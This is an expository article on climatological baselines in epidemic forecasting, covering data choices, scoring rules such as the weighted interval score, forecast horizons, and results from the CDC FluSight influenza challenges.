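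Forecasters routinely exclude some seasons. Flusion leaves out 2008–09 and 2009–10, which the H1N1 influenza pandemic affected, and 2020–21 and 2021–22, when influenza was scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic. Delphi dropped 2020–21 and 2021–22 for both influenza and COVID-19, because influenza admissions were negligible and COVID-19 admissions were so high that they would have overwhelmed the data from later years.

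Such choices have large effects when the record is short. If the example state had two more seasons on record, with 5 and 20 admissions in week 4, its median would fall from 248 to 147 and its lower quartile from 132 to 19. Leaving those winters out is reasonable because the measures that kept influenza down are unlikely to be repeated.

The size of an outbreak is a weaker reason to exclude it. Delphi justifies the exclusions in its summary by saying that the seasons were unusually large or small, but a forecaster who applied that rule every year would remove the seasons needed to estimate the outer quantiles. A better test is whether the forecaster has reason to think, before the season starts, that the conditions will not recur.

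A new influenza pandemic could begin in any year, so a baseline that excludes the 2009–10 season is a forecast for a winter without a pandemic. A forecaster could instead include that season with a weight equal to the chance of another pandemic. With a weight of 3%, the season would mainly affect the 0.975 and 0.99 quantiles.

Changes in reporting are harder to correct for because they are not always visible in the counts. US hospitals report admissions to CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), but the requirement to report influenza admissions lapsed after April 2024. If hospitals with a fifth of a state's admissions stop reporting, a true count of 250 appears as 200. Converting counts to population rates does not correct this, because the state's population has not changed.

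### Borrowing older series

When the 2023–24 season began, NHSN had only one season of data with a normal influenza pattern. Flusion was therefore also trained on two older sources, FluSurv-NET and ILI+. FluSurv-NET records laboratory-confirmed influenza hospitalizations in selected areas. ILI+ estimates the share of outpatient visits due to influenza by multiplying the share of visits for influenza-like illness by the share of laboratory tests that find influenza. If 5% of visits are for influenza-like illness and 20% of tests are positive, the estimate is 1%.

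To make the sources comparable, Ray and colleagues first converted NHSN admissions to rates and took the fourth root of every series to make the variation in busy and quiet weeks more similar. They then divided each series by its 95th percentile in that place and subtracted its mean. Delphi prepared older data in a similar way for one of its influenza models and found that the exact choice of scaling made little difference. Delphi had no comparable older series for COVID-19.

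A climatological baseline would also need to convert the old values into admissions. Suppose the 95th percentile of a state's ILI+ is 3% over 15 seasons, and the 95th percentile of its admissions is 600 over three seasons. Ignoring the fourth root and the mean, an ILI+ value of 1.5% from an earlier January becomes 1.5 / 3 × 600, or 300 admissions. The old series supplies the timing and relative size of past seasons, but the level comes from the three seasons of admissions. If those seasons were mild, every converted value will be too low.

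Comparing the series only over the seasons they share avoids this problem. If the 95th percentile of ILI+ was 2% in the three mild seasons, the same January value becomes 1.5 / 2 × 600, or 450. That calculation assumes that an outpatient visit corresponds to the same number of admissions in every season, which is doubtful when different viruses affect different age groups. IZ Summit Partners' *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026) reports that influenza A peaked in late December of the 2025–26 season and influenza B in March, with higher rates of type B among people aged 5 to 24. Young people with influenza need hospital care less often than old people, so a wave of type B could raise outpatient visits more than admissions.

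Ray and colleagues tested how much the additional data helped by retraining Flusion's main component without some of that data. They scored forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), an error measured in admissions, so lower is better.

| Training data | Average WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All sources, all places together | 30.3 | 94.7% |
| All sources, each state separately | 37.8 | 89.1% |
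| NHSN only, all places together | 41.5 | 83.8% |

Borrowing the older series reduced the error by 27%, and training on all places together reduced it by 20%. This is good evidence that other sources and places contain useful information. It is only indirect evidence about climatological baselines, because the component forecasts the change from the latest observation and can therefore learn from the shape of an old season even if the level is wrong.

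That difference may also explain why, oddly, the error fell slightly, from 30.3 to 29.1, without two corrections that Ray and colleagues had made to their data. They had adjusted FluSurv-NET for undercounting, which was worse in earlier seasons, and had used ILI+ in place of plain influenza-like illness. A climatological baseline takes its level directly from past values, so a forecaster building one should be more reluctant to skip these corrections.

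### A long record or a relevant one

Even a consistent series can become less relevant with age if the underlying process is non-stationary, meaning that its distribution changes over time. Shemetov and Weber list non-stationarity first among the challenges of forecasting influenza and COVID-19, and give changing vaccination rates, virus strains and mobility as causes.

How many past seasons to include depends on how fast the usual level of incidence is changing. Suppose this level falls each year and a forecaster estimates next season's level by averaging past seasons. Including more seasons reduces the chance error but biases the estimate upward, because the older seasons come from a time of higher incidence.

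| Annual decline | Seasons used | Bias | Chance error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 4% | 35% | 35% |
| 2% | 10 | 12% | 19% | 22% |
| 5% | 3 | 11% | 35% | 36% |
| 5% | 10 | 34% | 19% | 39% |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. With a decline of 2% a year, ten seasons are clearly better than three, but at 5% they are slightly worse. Influenza varies so much from one winter to the next that old seasons do more harm than good only when the level changes quite fast. A start in 2022 is easier to justify for COVID-19, because levels were far higher in its early years than in later ones. Aygün and colleagues used software to rebuild CMU-climate_baseline, and their version includes an optional factor that pulls forecasts towards zero, which would help if the coming season were milder than past ones.

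A forecaster can give older seasons less weight instead of choosing a cutoff. If each season gets 80% of the weight of the season after it, the effective sample size can't exceed (1 + 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or nine equally weighted seasons, however long the record is. At 90%, the limit is 19.

The shortest possible record is the previous season alone. In August 2025, CDC expected the combined peak in hospitalizations from COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20% of the previous season's. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak was within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not develop as experts had expected. Errors for the three diseases can partly cancel when they are added together, which cannot happen in a baseline for influenza alone.

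### The 2024–25 influenza season

Shemetov and Weber call 2024–25 the worst US influenza season in 15 years. Delphi had two usable earlier seasons of admissions data, and 2024–25 was higher and longer than either. A baseline that takes quantiles of raw counts cannot forecast anything above its highest past value, so wherever admissions passed that value, they were above all 23 quantiles.

A record of two seasons makes this kind of failure likely. The next season has a one-in-three chance of being the worst of the three, but the baseline assigns a probability of about 1% to anything above its top quantile.

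Pooling places widened the forecasts enough. Delphi found that the 90% ranges of climate_geo_agged contained 90% of influenza outcomes that season, although the model was otherwise inaccurate. Two years of data were too few to show how much seasons vary, but the differences between states made up for this. Those differences need not be the same size as the differences between seasons, so the good coverage was partly luck.

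An older series might not have been enough either. Forecasters usually leave out the 2009–10 pandemic season, and without it a borrowed record could have lacked any season as severe as 2024–25, even with perfect rescaling.

Adding 2024–25 to the record has the opposite effect. With three usable seasons and one count from each, every quantile from 0.8 upward equals the highest count, which in many states is from 2024–25. Whether this makes the upper quantiles too high depends on why admissions rose so much. Shemetov and Weber note that emergency department data showed a smaller increase, so a change in reporting may have contributed. If hospitals now report more of their admissions, the higher counts will continue, and the two earlier seasons will make the forecasts too low.

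## How forecasts are scored, and why the horizon matters

A climatological baseline can miss the outcome because its centre is too far away or its range is too narrow. A range that is too wide makes the baseline less useful even when the outcome falls inside it. To compare it with a last-value baseline, which usually has a narrower range, a forecaster needs a score that combines these errors in one number.

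### The weighted interval score

Most hubs now score forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS). *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater data, calls it the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that the COVID-19 hub adopted, which treats a forecast's 23 quantiles as a median and 11 intervals. For example, the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are the ends of the 90% interval.

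Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Its score is

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside. With K intervals, a median m and an outcome y,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over the intervals of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

The weight α/2 cancels the factor 2/α in the interval score's penalty for outcomes outside the interval, so each interval adds α/2 times its width plus any distance by which the outcome fell outside it.

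The example forecast for late January has a median of 250, a 50% interval from 105 to 409 and a 90% interval from 40 to 620. Suppose the last-value baseline, centred on 400, has a 50% interval from 330 to 470 and a 90% interval from 220 to 580. The state then records 300 admissions. Using only these two intervals, the calculation is:

| Part of the score | Climatological baseline | Last-value baseline |
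|---|---|---|
| Median | ½ × 50 = 25 | ½ × 100 = 50 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × 304 = 76 | 0.25 × 140 + 30 = 65 |
| 90% interval | 0.05 × 580 = 29 | 0.05 × 360 = 18 |
| Sum | 130 | 133 |
| WIS (sum / 2.5) | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The two forecasts score almost the same for different reasons. Most of the climatological baseline's score comes from the width of its intervals, while most of the last-value baseline's score comes from predicting too many admissions. If there had been 200 admissions, the climatological baseline would have scored 52 and the last-value baseline 121. With 450 admissions, they would have scored 98 and 31, respectively.

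If a forecast is a single number, the WIS equals its absolute error. In the example, a single-number forecast of 250 would have scored 50, slightly better than the full climatological forecast, but it would do worse over many seasons. If each of the 28 past counts behind the example forecast occurred once as the outcome, the single-number forecast would average 149 and the full forecast 90. The WIS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

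Ray and colleagues write the same score as an average over quantiles. A quantile q at level p contributes 2 × p × (y − q) if the outcome y is above q and 2 × (1 − p) × (q − y) if it is below. For the 0.95 quantile, an outcome 100 admissions above q therefore contributes 19 times as much as an outcome 100 below it. Once the outcome is above every quantile, each further admission adds exactly one to the WIS. This happened to a baseline built from raw counts wherever admissions in 2024–25 passed their earlier record.

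### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. A 90% interval should contain about 90% of outcomes. Forecasters usually check several levels, because a forecast can be right at one and wrong at another. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2022–23 the 50% intervals of FluSight's last-value baseline contained 49% of outcomes, but its 95% intervals contained only 74%. The baseline's distribution therefore had about the right width in the middle, but its tails were much too short.

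Good coverage alone does not make a forecast useful. A forecaster could achieve 90% coverage by giving a range from zero to a million in nine weeks out of ten and an impossible range in the tenth. The WIS would penalize these forecasts because it includes the width of the range.

Very poor coverage can also show up as a WIS close to the absolute error of the median. In 2021–22, the 95% intervals of one FluSight model, GH-Flusight, contained 13% of outcomes. Its quantiles were so close together that it was almost a single-number forecast, so its average WIS (30.9) was nearly equal to the average absolute error of its median (31.9). The last-value baseline's WIS that season was 17.0, well below its absolute error of 24.1.

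### Relative WIS and missing forecasts

Relative WIS is one model's WIS divided by another's. For the single outcome in the example, the climatological baseline's relative WIS is 52.0 / 53.2, or 0.98.

Over a whole season the comparison is harder because teams skip weeks and places. A model that submits only in quiet weeks will have a low average WIS whatever its quality. Hubs therefore compare models in pairs, each pair on the forecasts that both submitted. Ray and colleagues describe the calculation:

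θ of a model = geometric mean, over all models, of (its mean WIS / the other model's mean WIS on shared forecasts)

relative WIS = θ of the model / θ of the baseline

When no forecasts are missing, this reduces to the simple ratio. Otherwise, the correction can reverse a result. In FluSight's 2022–23 season, the statistical model UNC_IDD-InfluPaint had an average WIS of 61.1, compared with 67.7 for the baseline, but it had submitted only 76% of the possible forecasts. Once the missing forecasts were accounted for, its relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline.

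Small differences in relative WIS are hard to distinguish from chance. The usual test, Diebold–Mariano, checks whether the average difference between two models' scores is larger than chance would produce. Bracher and colleagues note that it has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of many places at once, whose errors are correlated. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports differences in scores without a formal test for a similar reason. When 50 states share one epidemic, a relative WIS of 0.95 over a single winter is weak evidence that a model is better.

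### The logarithmic score

FluSight's earlier challenges used a different score and a different target. Teams forecast influenza-like illness from 2014–15 to 2019–20 and hospital admissions from 2021–22 onward (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*). In the first period, teams assigned probabilities to bins, and their score was the natural logarithm of the probability they had assigned to the correct bin. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a probability of 0.3 scores −1.20. The exponential of a model's average score is the probability it typically assigned to the correct bin.

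Until the 2018–19 challenge, the organisers also counted the probability in nearby bins. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) gives the example of a season that peaks in week 20. A forecast that gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 to weeks 19, 20 and 21 would score ln(0.6), or −0.51.

That allowance made the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the peak will come in week 19, 20 or 21 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The honest forecast scores 0 if the peak comes in week 20 and ln(0.75), or −0.29, if it comes in week 19 or 21. A forecast that puts all its probability on week 20 scores 0 in all three cases. Teams could therefore improve their scores by reporting more certainty than they had. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2019) examines this incentive in detail. A climatological baseline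 doesn't benefit in this way, because its spread comes directly from past seasons.

The logarithmic score and the WIS can also rank forecasts differently when both miss by a lot. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a quantity that turned out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the second has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first has a slightly better logarithmic score (−9.37 against −9.69) because its heavier tail makes 190 a little less improbable. The second has a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles are closer to 190. If the forecasts were of demand for hospital beds, the second would have been more useful, since its 0.95 quantile was 128 beds and the first forecast's was 118.

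A climatological baseline is often wider than the forecast it is compared with, so in an extreme season it can fare better under the logarithmic score than under the WIS, provided it gives the outcome some probability. If it gives none, its logarithmic score drops to FluSight's floor of −10. FluSight also changed its official baseline from seasonal history to the last observed value, so a model's advantage over "the baseline" before 2020 is not comparable with its advantage afterwards.

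Scores based on bins are still useful when the forecasts come in bins. Traders on the betting platform Polymarket, for example, bet on fixed ranges of an outcome. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) converts the forecasts from FluSight's models to the same ranges, then uses bin-based scores to compare them with Polymarket.

### Counts or logarithms

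Because the WIS is measured in admissions, places with many admissions dominate its average. If single-number forecasts are 20% too low in two states, one with 2,000 admissions and one with 20, the errors are 400 and 4, so the large state contributes 99% of the total. A model could be useless in 20 small states without much effect on its average score.

Peak weeks dominate the average score in the same way. In the 2022–23 season, weekly US influenza admissions rose from about 1,000 at the start of October to 26,600 in early December. The FluSight ensemble had its worst average WIS for forecasts of late November and early December and its best for a week in May, when there was little influenza. Longer horizons can also dominate because their errors are usually larger, and Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at the average for each horizon separately.

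An alternative is to calculate the WIS from the logarithms of the outcome and of every quantile, usually after adding 1 to each value so that zero has a logarithm. Errors then become approximately relative, so the two states above count almost equally.

For the outcome of 300 in the example, the climatological baseline scores 0.23 on the log scale and the last-value baseline scores 0.15, although they were nearly tied on the scale of counts. The difference comes mainly from the lower half of the climatological range. A count of 105 is only 195 below the outcome, but the outcome is almost three times as large. A baseline that includes very mild seasons therefore looks worse on the log scale than on the scale of counts whenever influenza is circulating at an ordinary level.

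Taking logarithms also makes missing the start of a wave count for much more than missing its decline. Suppose a model forecasts 50 admissions at the start of a wave and 200 occur, then forecasts 650 just after the peak and 500 occur. Both forecasts are wrong by 150, but on the log scale the first error is 1.37 and the second is 0.26.

The choice of scale can change whether a model beats the baseline. In 2022–23, the WIS of JHU_IDD-CovidSP, a mechanistic model from Johns Hopkins University, was 1.88 times the baseline's on the scale of counts and 0.82 times the baseline's on the log scale. This reversal was unusual, and the same five models ranked highest on both scales.

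The log scale has its own distortion near zero. Forecasting one admission when four occur is as large an error as forecasting 1,000 when 2,500 occur, although the difference between one and four would not matter to a hospital. Small states and summer weeks therefore affect the overall score out of proportion to their importance for public health. Errors in raw counts better reflect the consequences of a wrong forecast for bed planning, while the log scale is more useful for judging how well a model anticipates growth.

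### When seasonal history beats the last value

The latest count is very informative about next week but much less so about next month, whereas a climatological baseline is equally accurate at every horizon. The baseline should therefore become more accurate than a forecast based on the latest count at some horizon, which a short calculation can identify.

Each observation equals the usual value for that time of year plus an anomaly. The anomalies have variance s², and two anomalies h weeks apart have correlation r(h). D is the change in the usual value between the week of the last observation and the target week.

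A climatological forecast of the usual value is wrong by the whole of the target week's anomaly, so its mean squared error is

climatology: s²

The last value is wrong by the difference between the two anomalies plus the change in the usual value. Each anomaly contributes s², and their correlation removes 2r(h)s²:

last value: 2s²(1 − r(h)) + D²

Setting the two equal shows that seasonal history is more accurate when

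r(h) < ½ + D² / (2s²)

If the usual value does not change, carrying the last value forward is as accurate as climatology when the correlation is 0.5. It becomes less accurate as the correlation falls further, and at zero correlation its squared error is twice that of climatology, because the error then combines two unrelated anomalies, the one in the target week and the one carried forward.

A common assumption is that the correlation falls by the same factor each week. If that factor is 0.8, the correlation after h weeks is 0.8 to the power h:

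| Weeks after the last observation | Correlation | Last value's squared error, as a multiple of climatology's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.18 |

The exact crossing is at ln(0.5) / ln(0.8), or 3.1 weeks. FluSight's horizon 0 is already one week beyond the last observation, so the crossing falls between horizons 2 and 3. On these assumptions, the last-value baseline is harder to beat at three of the hub's four horizons.

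When the usual value changes, climatology becomes the better forecast at a shorter horizon. If the usual value rises or falls by half a standard deviation of the anomalies (D = 0.5s), climatology is better once the correlation drops below 0.625, which happens after 2.1 weeks. If it changes by a full standard deviation or more, climatology is better whatever the correlation.

With few past seasons, the crossing comes at a longer horizon. The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the usual value, but an average of n past seasons has its own error, which raises climatology's squared error to s²(1 + 1/n). With no seasonal change, the two methods then cross at a correlation of ½ − 1/(2n), or 0.375 for four seasons.

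| Weekly correlation | Usual value known, no change | Usual value known, changes by 0.5s | Four past seasons, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 weeks | 0.9 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 0.8 | 3.1 weeks | 2.1 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 4.5 weeks | 9.3 weeks |

A climatological baseline built from a short record may not become more accurate than the last observed value within the horizons that a hub scores, even if one built from a long record would. The horizon at which the baseline becomes more accurate also depends heavily on the weekly correlation, which is hard to estimate from a few seasons. A weighted average of the two forecasts can beat both.

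### Where epidemics depart from the formula

The formula uses the squared error of a single number, whereas the WIS scores a whole distribution. If both forecasts have bell-shaped distributions of the right width, the crossing stays the same, because each method's expected score is then proportional to its typical error. If one is too narrow, its score gets worse and the crossing moves. The 74% coverage of FluSight's baseline in 2022–23 suggests that its WIS was worse than its median's accuracy alone would imply. A climatological baseline built from two seasons has the same weakness.

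A more serious problem is that the variance of anomalies changes during an epidemic. Suppose that admissions normally double every two weeks in early winter, so that 100 now become 283 in three weeks. In a season that runs two weeks early, the state has 200 admissions now and will have 566 in three weeks. Climatology does better in this case, with an error of 283 against 366 for the last value. In a season that runs two weeks late, the counts are 50 and 141, and the last value does better, with an error of 91 against 142 for climatology. In both seasons the current anomaly perfectly predicts the anomaly in three weeks, but the anomaly almost triples over that time, so carrying the count forward still gives a poor forecast.

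After the peak, a shift in timing can reverse the sign of the anomaly. In the example state, the season that peaked early had 430 admissions in week 1, compared with a four-season average of 304, and 235 in week 4, compared with an average of 291. If many seasons behave like this, admissions in early and late winter are negatively correlated, and a forecast that repeats the last value has more than twice the squared error of climatology.

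Growth also tends to continue from one week to the next. The last-value baseline's random steps are independent, so it gives too little probability to several rises in a row, and its forecast range is too narrow when an epidemic takes off, even if its coverage over a whole year is accurate.

Data revisions hurt the last-value baseline more than they hurt climatology. If the newest count is incomplete, the last-value baseline repeats the shortfall at every horizon, whereas climatology uses counts from past seasons, which have long been final. For FluSight, the effect was usually small. In 2021–22, 94% of updates to state counts changed them by fewer than ten admissions, as did 83% in 2022–23.

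The correlation and the variance both depend on the phase of the season, so the crossing does too, and a whole-season average can hide it. Relative scores can also change with the horizon. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, the best models' average WIS was about 20% lower than a last-value baseline's, but the advantage shrank to about 10% at the longest horizons.

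### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

Different baselines are strong at different horizons, so the share of models that beat the baseline depends on which one the evaluator chose. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 preprint, compared ten types of baseline on data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. Between 10% and 93% of the influenza models did better than the baseline, depending on which one was used. Some baselines also substantially changed the models' ranking, and none of the ten met all the preprint's criteria for a suitable baseline.

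The share of models that beat the baseline can vary this widely because models in a hub tend to have similar scores, so a moderate change in the baseline's accuracy can change the share a lot. In FluSight's 2022–23 season, 12 of the 17 other entries beat the official baseline. If the baseline's WIS had been 25% lower, only about four would have beaten it, and if it had been 20% higher, about 15 would have.

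Dividing every model's overall score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a change in order needs another explanation. One possibility is that the evaluator divides separately for each place or horizon and then averages the ratios. For example, model A might have errors of 10 at a short horizon and 40 at a long one, while model B has errors of 20 and 25.

| Baseline's errors (short, long) | Model A's average ratio | Model B's average ratio |
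|---|---|---|
| 20, 40 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 40, 20 | 1.13 | 0.88 |

Model A scores better than model B relative to the first baseline, which resembles a last-value forecast, but worse relative to the second, which is stronger at the long horizon. A geometric mean of the ratios puts A ahead with either baseline.

*Baselines_Application_Data* (Stapper, 2025) provides the code and data for the preprint. *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl* (Stapper and Funk) documents software with ten baseline models, ranging from the last value to standard statistical models with trends and seasons. By default, the "marginal" model averages all past observations, regardless of the time of year. The model closest to a climatological baseline averages observations from similar dates within a window. Users choose separately how to put intervals around that average, for example by resampling past forecast errors.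 Two evaluators could therefore both report a "seasonal baseline" with the same centre but very different quantiles.

*Mind the Baseline* also found that a well-calibrated baseline does not necessarily forecast well. For example, the 90% interval of a marginal forecast may contain 90% of outcomes over a full year because it covers the whole range from summer to winter, but it is far too wide to be helpful in any particular week. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between a baseline that is well calibrated and one that is hard to beat.

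There is little agreement on which baseline to prefer. The European COVID-19 evaluation used a last-value baseline and notes that the appropriate choice for epidemics is not obvious. The EPIFORGE guidelines, in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, advise researchers to justify their choice and mention both seasonal averages and autoregression, which predicts each value from recent ones. *EpiFlow* uses an autoregressive baseline, so its relative WIS is not comparable with FluSight's. Reporting results against both a climatological and a last-value baseline, separately for each horizon, would avoid most of the difficulty with very little extra work.

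Pappenberger, Ramos and colleagues (2015) tested the question on a larger scale in hydrology. In *How do I know if my forecasts are better?*, they compared 23 benchmarks for the European Flood Awareness System, using a score for full distributions that the WIS approximates. The system easily beat its standard benchmark at the time, long-term averages of river flow, so comparisons with those averages made it look more skilful than it was. The most useful benchmark overall came from running the latest rainfall and temperature through the hydrological model. Within individual seasons, however, the hardest benchmarks to beat were based on the weather on the same calendar date in the past 20 years.

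Results for rivers do not transfer directly to influenza, because the speed at which anomalies fade varies among rivers and differs between rivers and epidemics. Experience with the flood system does suggest that an average of past outcomes can be too easy to beat, and that a baseline becomes harder to beat when it uses seasonal history in more detail.

### Apparent skill from pooled climatologies

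A reference forecast can also be too weak because it mixes places with different usual levels. Hamill and Juras pointed out this problem in weather forecasting in 2006.

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a state will have more than five influenza admissions per 100,000 people in a week of January. This happens in 10% of years in one state and 90% in another. The average across the two states is 50%, so a pooled climatology gives that probability for both. On Brier's scale from 0 to 2, that forecast scores 0.50 on average. A forecast of 10% in the first state and 90% in the second scores 0.18, an apparent improvement of 64%. But this forecast uses only each state's own history, and it doesn't distinguish a bad January from a good one in either state.

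The remedy is to compare each state's forecasts with that state's own climatology, then average the results. The improvement in the example is then correctly zero. Mixing times of year has the same effect as mixing places. Any model that puts influenza in the winter will appear skilful against a marginal baseline that covers the whole year.

A last-value baseline largely avoids the problem because it starts from each state's current level. Pooled models such as Delphi's climate_geo_agged have the problem, so if an evaluator used that model as the reference, much of the other models' advantage would come from accounting for which states usually have high rates.

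Pooling can similarly hide faults in coverage. If a 90% interval contains every outcome in half of the states and 80% of outcomes in the other half, the average is 90%, although the interval is too wide in the first group and too narrow in the second. The 90% coverage that Delphi found for climate_geo_agged in the 2024–25 influenza season could be such an average, since the model gives high-rate and low-rate states the same per-capita range.

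## Results for influenza

Most of the evidence on how climatological baselines compare with other influenza models comes from CDC's forecasting challenges before 2020, which used seasonal history as their baseline. Teams in those challenges forecast the percentage of outpatient visits that were for influenza-like illness, both nationally and in ten federal health regions. FluSight teams now forecast hospital admissions, and the baseline is the last observed value, so the more recent results don't show how models compare with seasonal history.

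### The 2015–16 challenge

McGowan and colleagues compared 14 models from 11 teams with a historical average that they built from 17 past seasons using kernel density estimation. They report each model's skill, which is roughly the probability it typically assigned to a range 1.5 percentage points wide around the outcome.

The challenge counted horizons from the latest data, which came out about a week late. "One week ahead" was therefore the week that had just ended, and "two weeks ahead" was the week in progress. Only the three- and four-week-ahead forecasts covered future weeks. FluSight now counts horizons from the week in progress, so these four would be horizons −1 to 2.

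| National forecasts, 2015–16 | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of the historical average | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Median skill of the 14 models | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Skill of the average of all models' forecasts | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Models that beat the historical average | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The historical average had almost the same skill at every horizon, as expected of a forecast that ignores current data. The median model was much better than the historical average for the week just ended, no better for the current week, and clearly worse for the next two weeks.

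A model could score below the historical average even if it was usually closer to the outcome, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes confident errors. For example, a model that gives the right range a probability of 0.7 in four weeks out of five and 0.001 in the fifth has a skill of 0.19, less than half that of the historical average. The historical average is a wide forecast and rarely makes such an error, so part of its success in 2015–16 may reflect the other models' overconfidence.

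Averaging the forecasts protects against the same kind of error. If one model gives the right range a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.05, their typical skill, the geometric mean of the two probabilities, is 0.17, but the average forecast gives that range a probability of 0.325. This helps explain why the average of all 14 models beat the historical baseline at four weeks, although only three of the models did so individually.

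Teams also forecast the season's starting week, peak week and peak height. Nine models beat the historical average on peak height and six on peak week. Only one beat it on the starting week, and that model relied on historical predictions for part of the season before switching to a machine-learning method. The season was hard to time. It started in week 3 nationally, whereas the previous season had started in week 47.

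### Seven seasons of forecasts

Results from a single season are weak evidence of how models perform in general. In *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting*, Reich, Brooks and colleagues (2019) compared 22 models from five institutions over the seven seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. Their historical baseline fits a smooth seasonal curve to data from other seasons and does not change its forecast during a season.

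At one week ahead, 15 of the 22 models beat this baseline in at least six of the seven seasons. More than half did so at two weeks, but only seven did at four weeks. The paper is inconsistent about three weeks. The abstract includes it among the horizons at which over half of the models were better, but the discussion groups it with four weeks, where fewer were.

The standard of six seasons out of seven is strict. A model with an even chance of beating the baseline each season would meet it one time in 16, but a model that wins four seasons out of five in the long run would miss it 42% of the time. Seven models met the standard at four weeks, well above the number expected by chance, and some of the other 15 may also have been slightly better than the baseline. The 22 models include the baseline itself and two other reference models that ignore the current season.

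The advantage also shrank as the horizon lengthened. A mechanistic model from Columbia University had the highest average score for weekly forecasts. On the same kind of scale as in 2015–16, it scored 0.55, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31 at one, two, three and four weeks ahead, while the historical baseline averaged about 0.26 over the ten regions and the country as a whole. At four weeks, even this model assigned the correct range only about five percentage points more probability than the baseline did.

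Seasonal history was more informative in some regions than in others. In Region 1, which covers New England, the baseline scored 0.37 and the models that beat it averaged 0.54. In Region 6, which covers Texas and four neighbouring states, the scores were 0.12 and 0.24. Some of this difference comes from the scoring rule, which in every region accepted any value within half a percentage point of the outcome. In 2015–16, visits for influenza-like illness peaked at 5.6% in Region 6 and 2.5% in Region 1, so this tolerance was proportionally much stricter in Region 6.

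Reich and colleagues had a better sample than a single challenge could provide, but the teams produced most of these forecasts after the seasons had ended, using only data from before each forecast date. For the seasons before 2014–15, they could not always recover the figures as first published. The teams also designed their models knowing how the seasons had turned out, which may have helped them despite the limits on training data. This could be one reason why a larger share of models beat the historical baseline at four weeks in this comparison (32%) than in the 2015–16 challenge (21%).

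Incomplete data seriously impaired models that relied on the latest figures. About 10% of the weekly percentages later changed by more than half a percentage point. That share was more than 50% in Region 9, which includes California, and less than 1% in Region 5, around the Great Lakes. When the first figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, four leading models scored 0.29 lower on average, after adjusting for the model, the target and the time of year. A loss of that size would eliminate the best model's advantage at any horizon over forecasts based on seasonal history, which revisions do not affect.

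### Mechanistic and statistical models

The results from 2015–16 look bad for mechanistic models. Counting by the labels that McGowan and colleagues gave the models, the numbers that beat the historical average nationally were:

| Type of model | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic (6 models) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Statistical (8 models) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The paper's text refers to five mechanistic models instead of six, but the count at four weeks would be zero however the models were classified. Across all regions, after controlling for location and week, the statistical models were significantly better than the mechanistic ones at forecasting two, three and four weeks ahead and at forecasting the peak week.

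The table understates the skill of one mechanistic model, an SIR model driven by humidity and school vacations. Its team submitted its first forecast in week 4, after five of the 19 scored weeks, and the organisers gave each missing forecast the minimum score of −10. Without those penalties, the model's skill would have been about 0.80 instead of 0.06 one week ahead and 0.50 instead of 0.04 two weeks ahead, both above the historical average's skill for the whole period. Three and four weeks ahead, it would still have been far below the historical average.

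Skill also varied widely among models of the same type. Two of the mechanistic entries combined the same four compartmental models with the same three fitting methods, but they scaled the illness data differently and used different recent data. One had a skill of 0.88 at one week and 0.30 at four weeks, while the other had 0.58 and 0.10. With so few models, the average for a type depends heavily on choices like these.

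Over seven seasons, the two types were close. Reich and colleagues compared the three best statistical models with the three best compartmental ones:

| Target | Statistical | Compartmental |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week ahead | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 2 weeks ahead | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 3 weeks ahead | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 weeks ahead | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Start of season | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Peak week | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Height of peak | 0.32 | 0.27 |

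All seven compartmental models had higher average scores across all targets than the historical baseline. The five models that scored lower than the baseline were all non-mechanistic, and four of them were components of a larger Delphi system or simple reference models, not designed to stand alone. Adding biological detail did not help, at least in Columbia's models, where the three versions with a stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious all ranked below the three without it.

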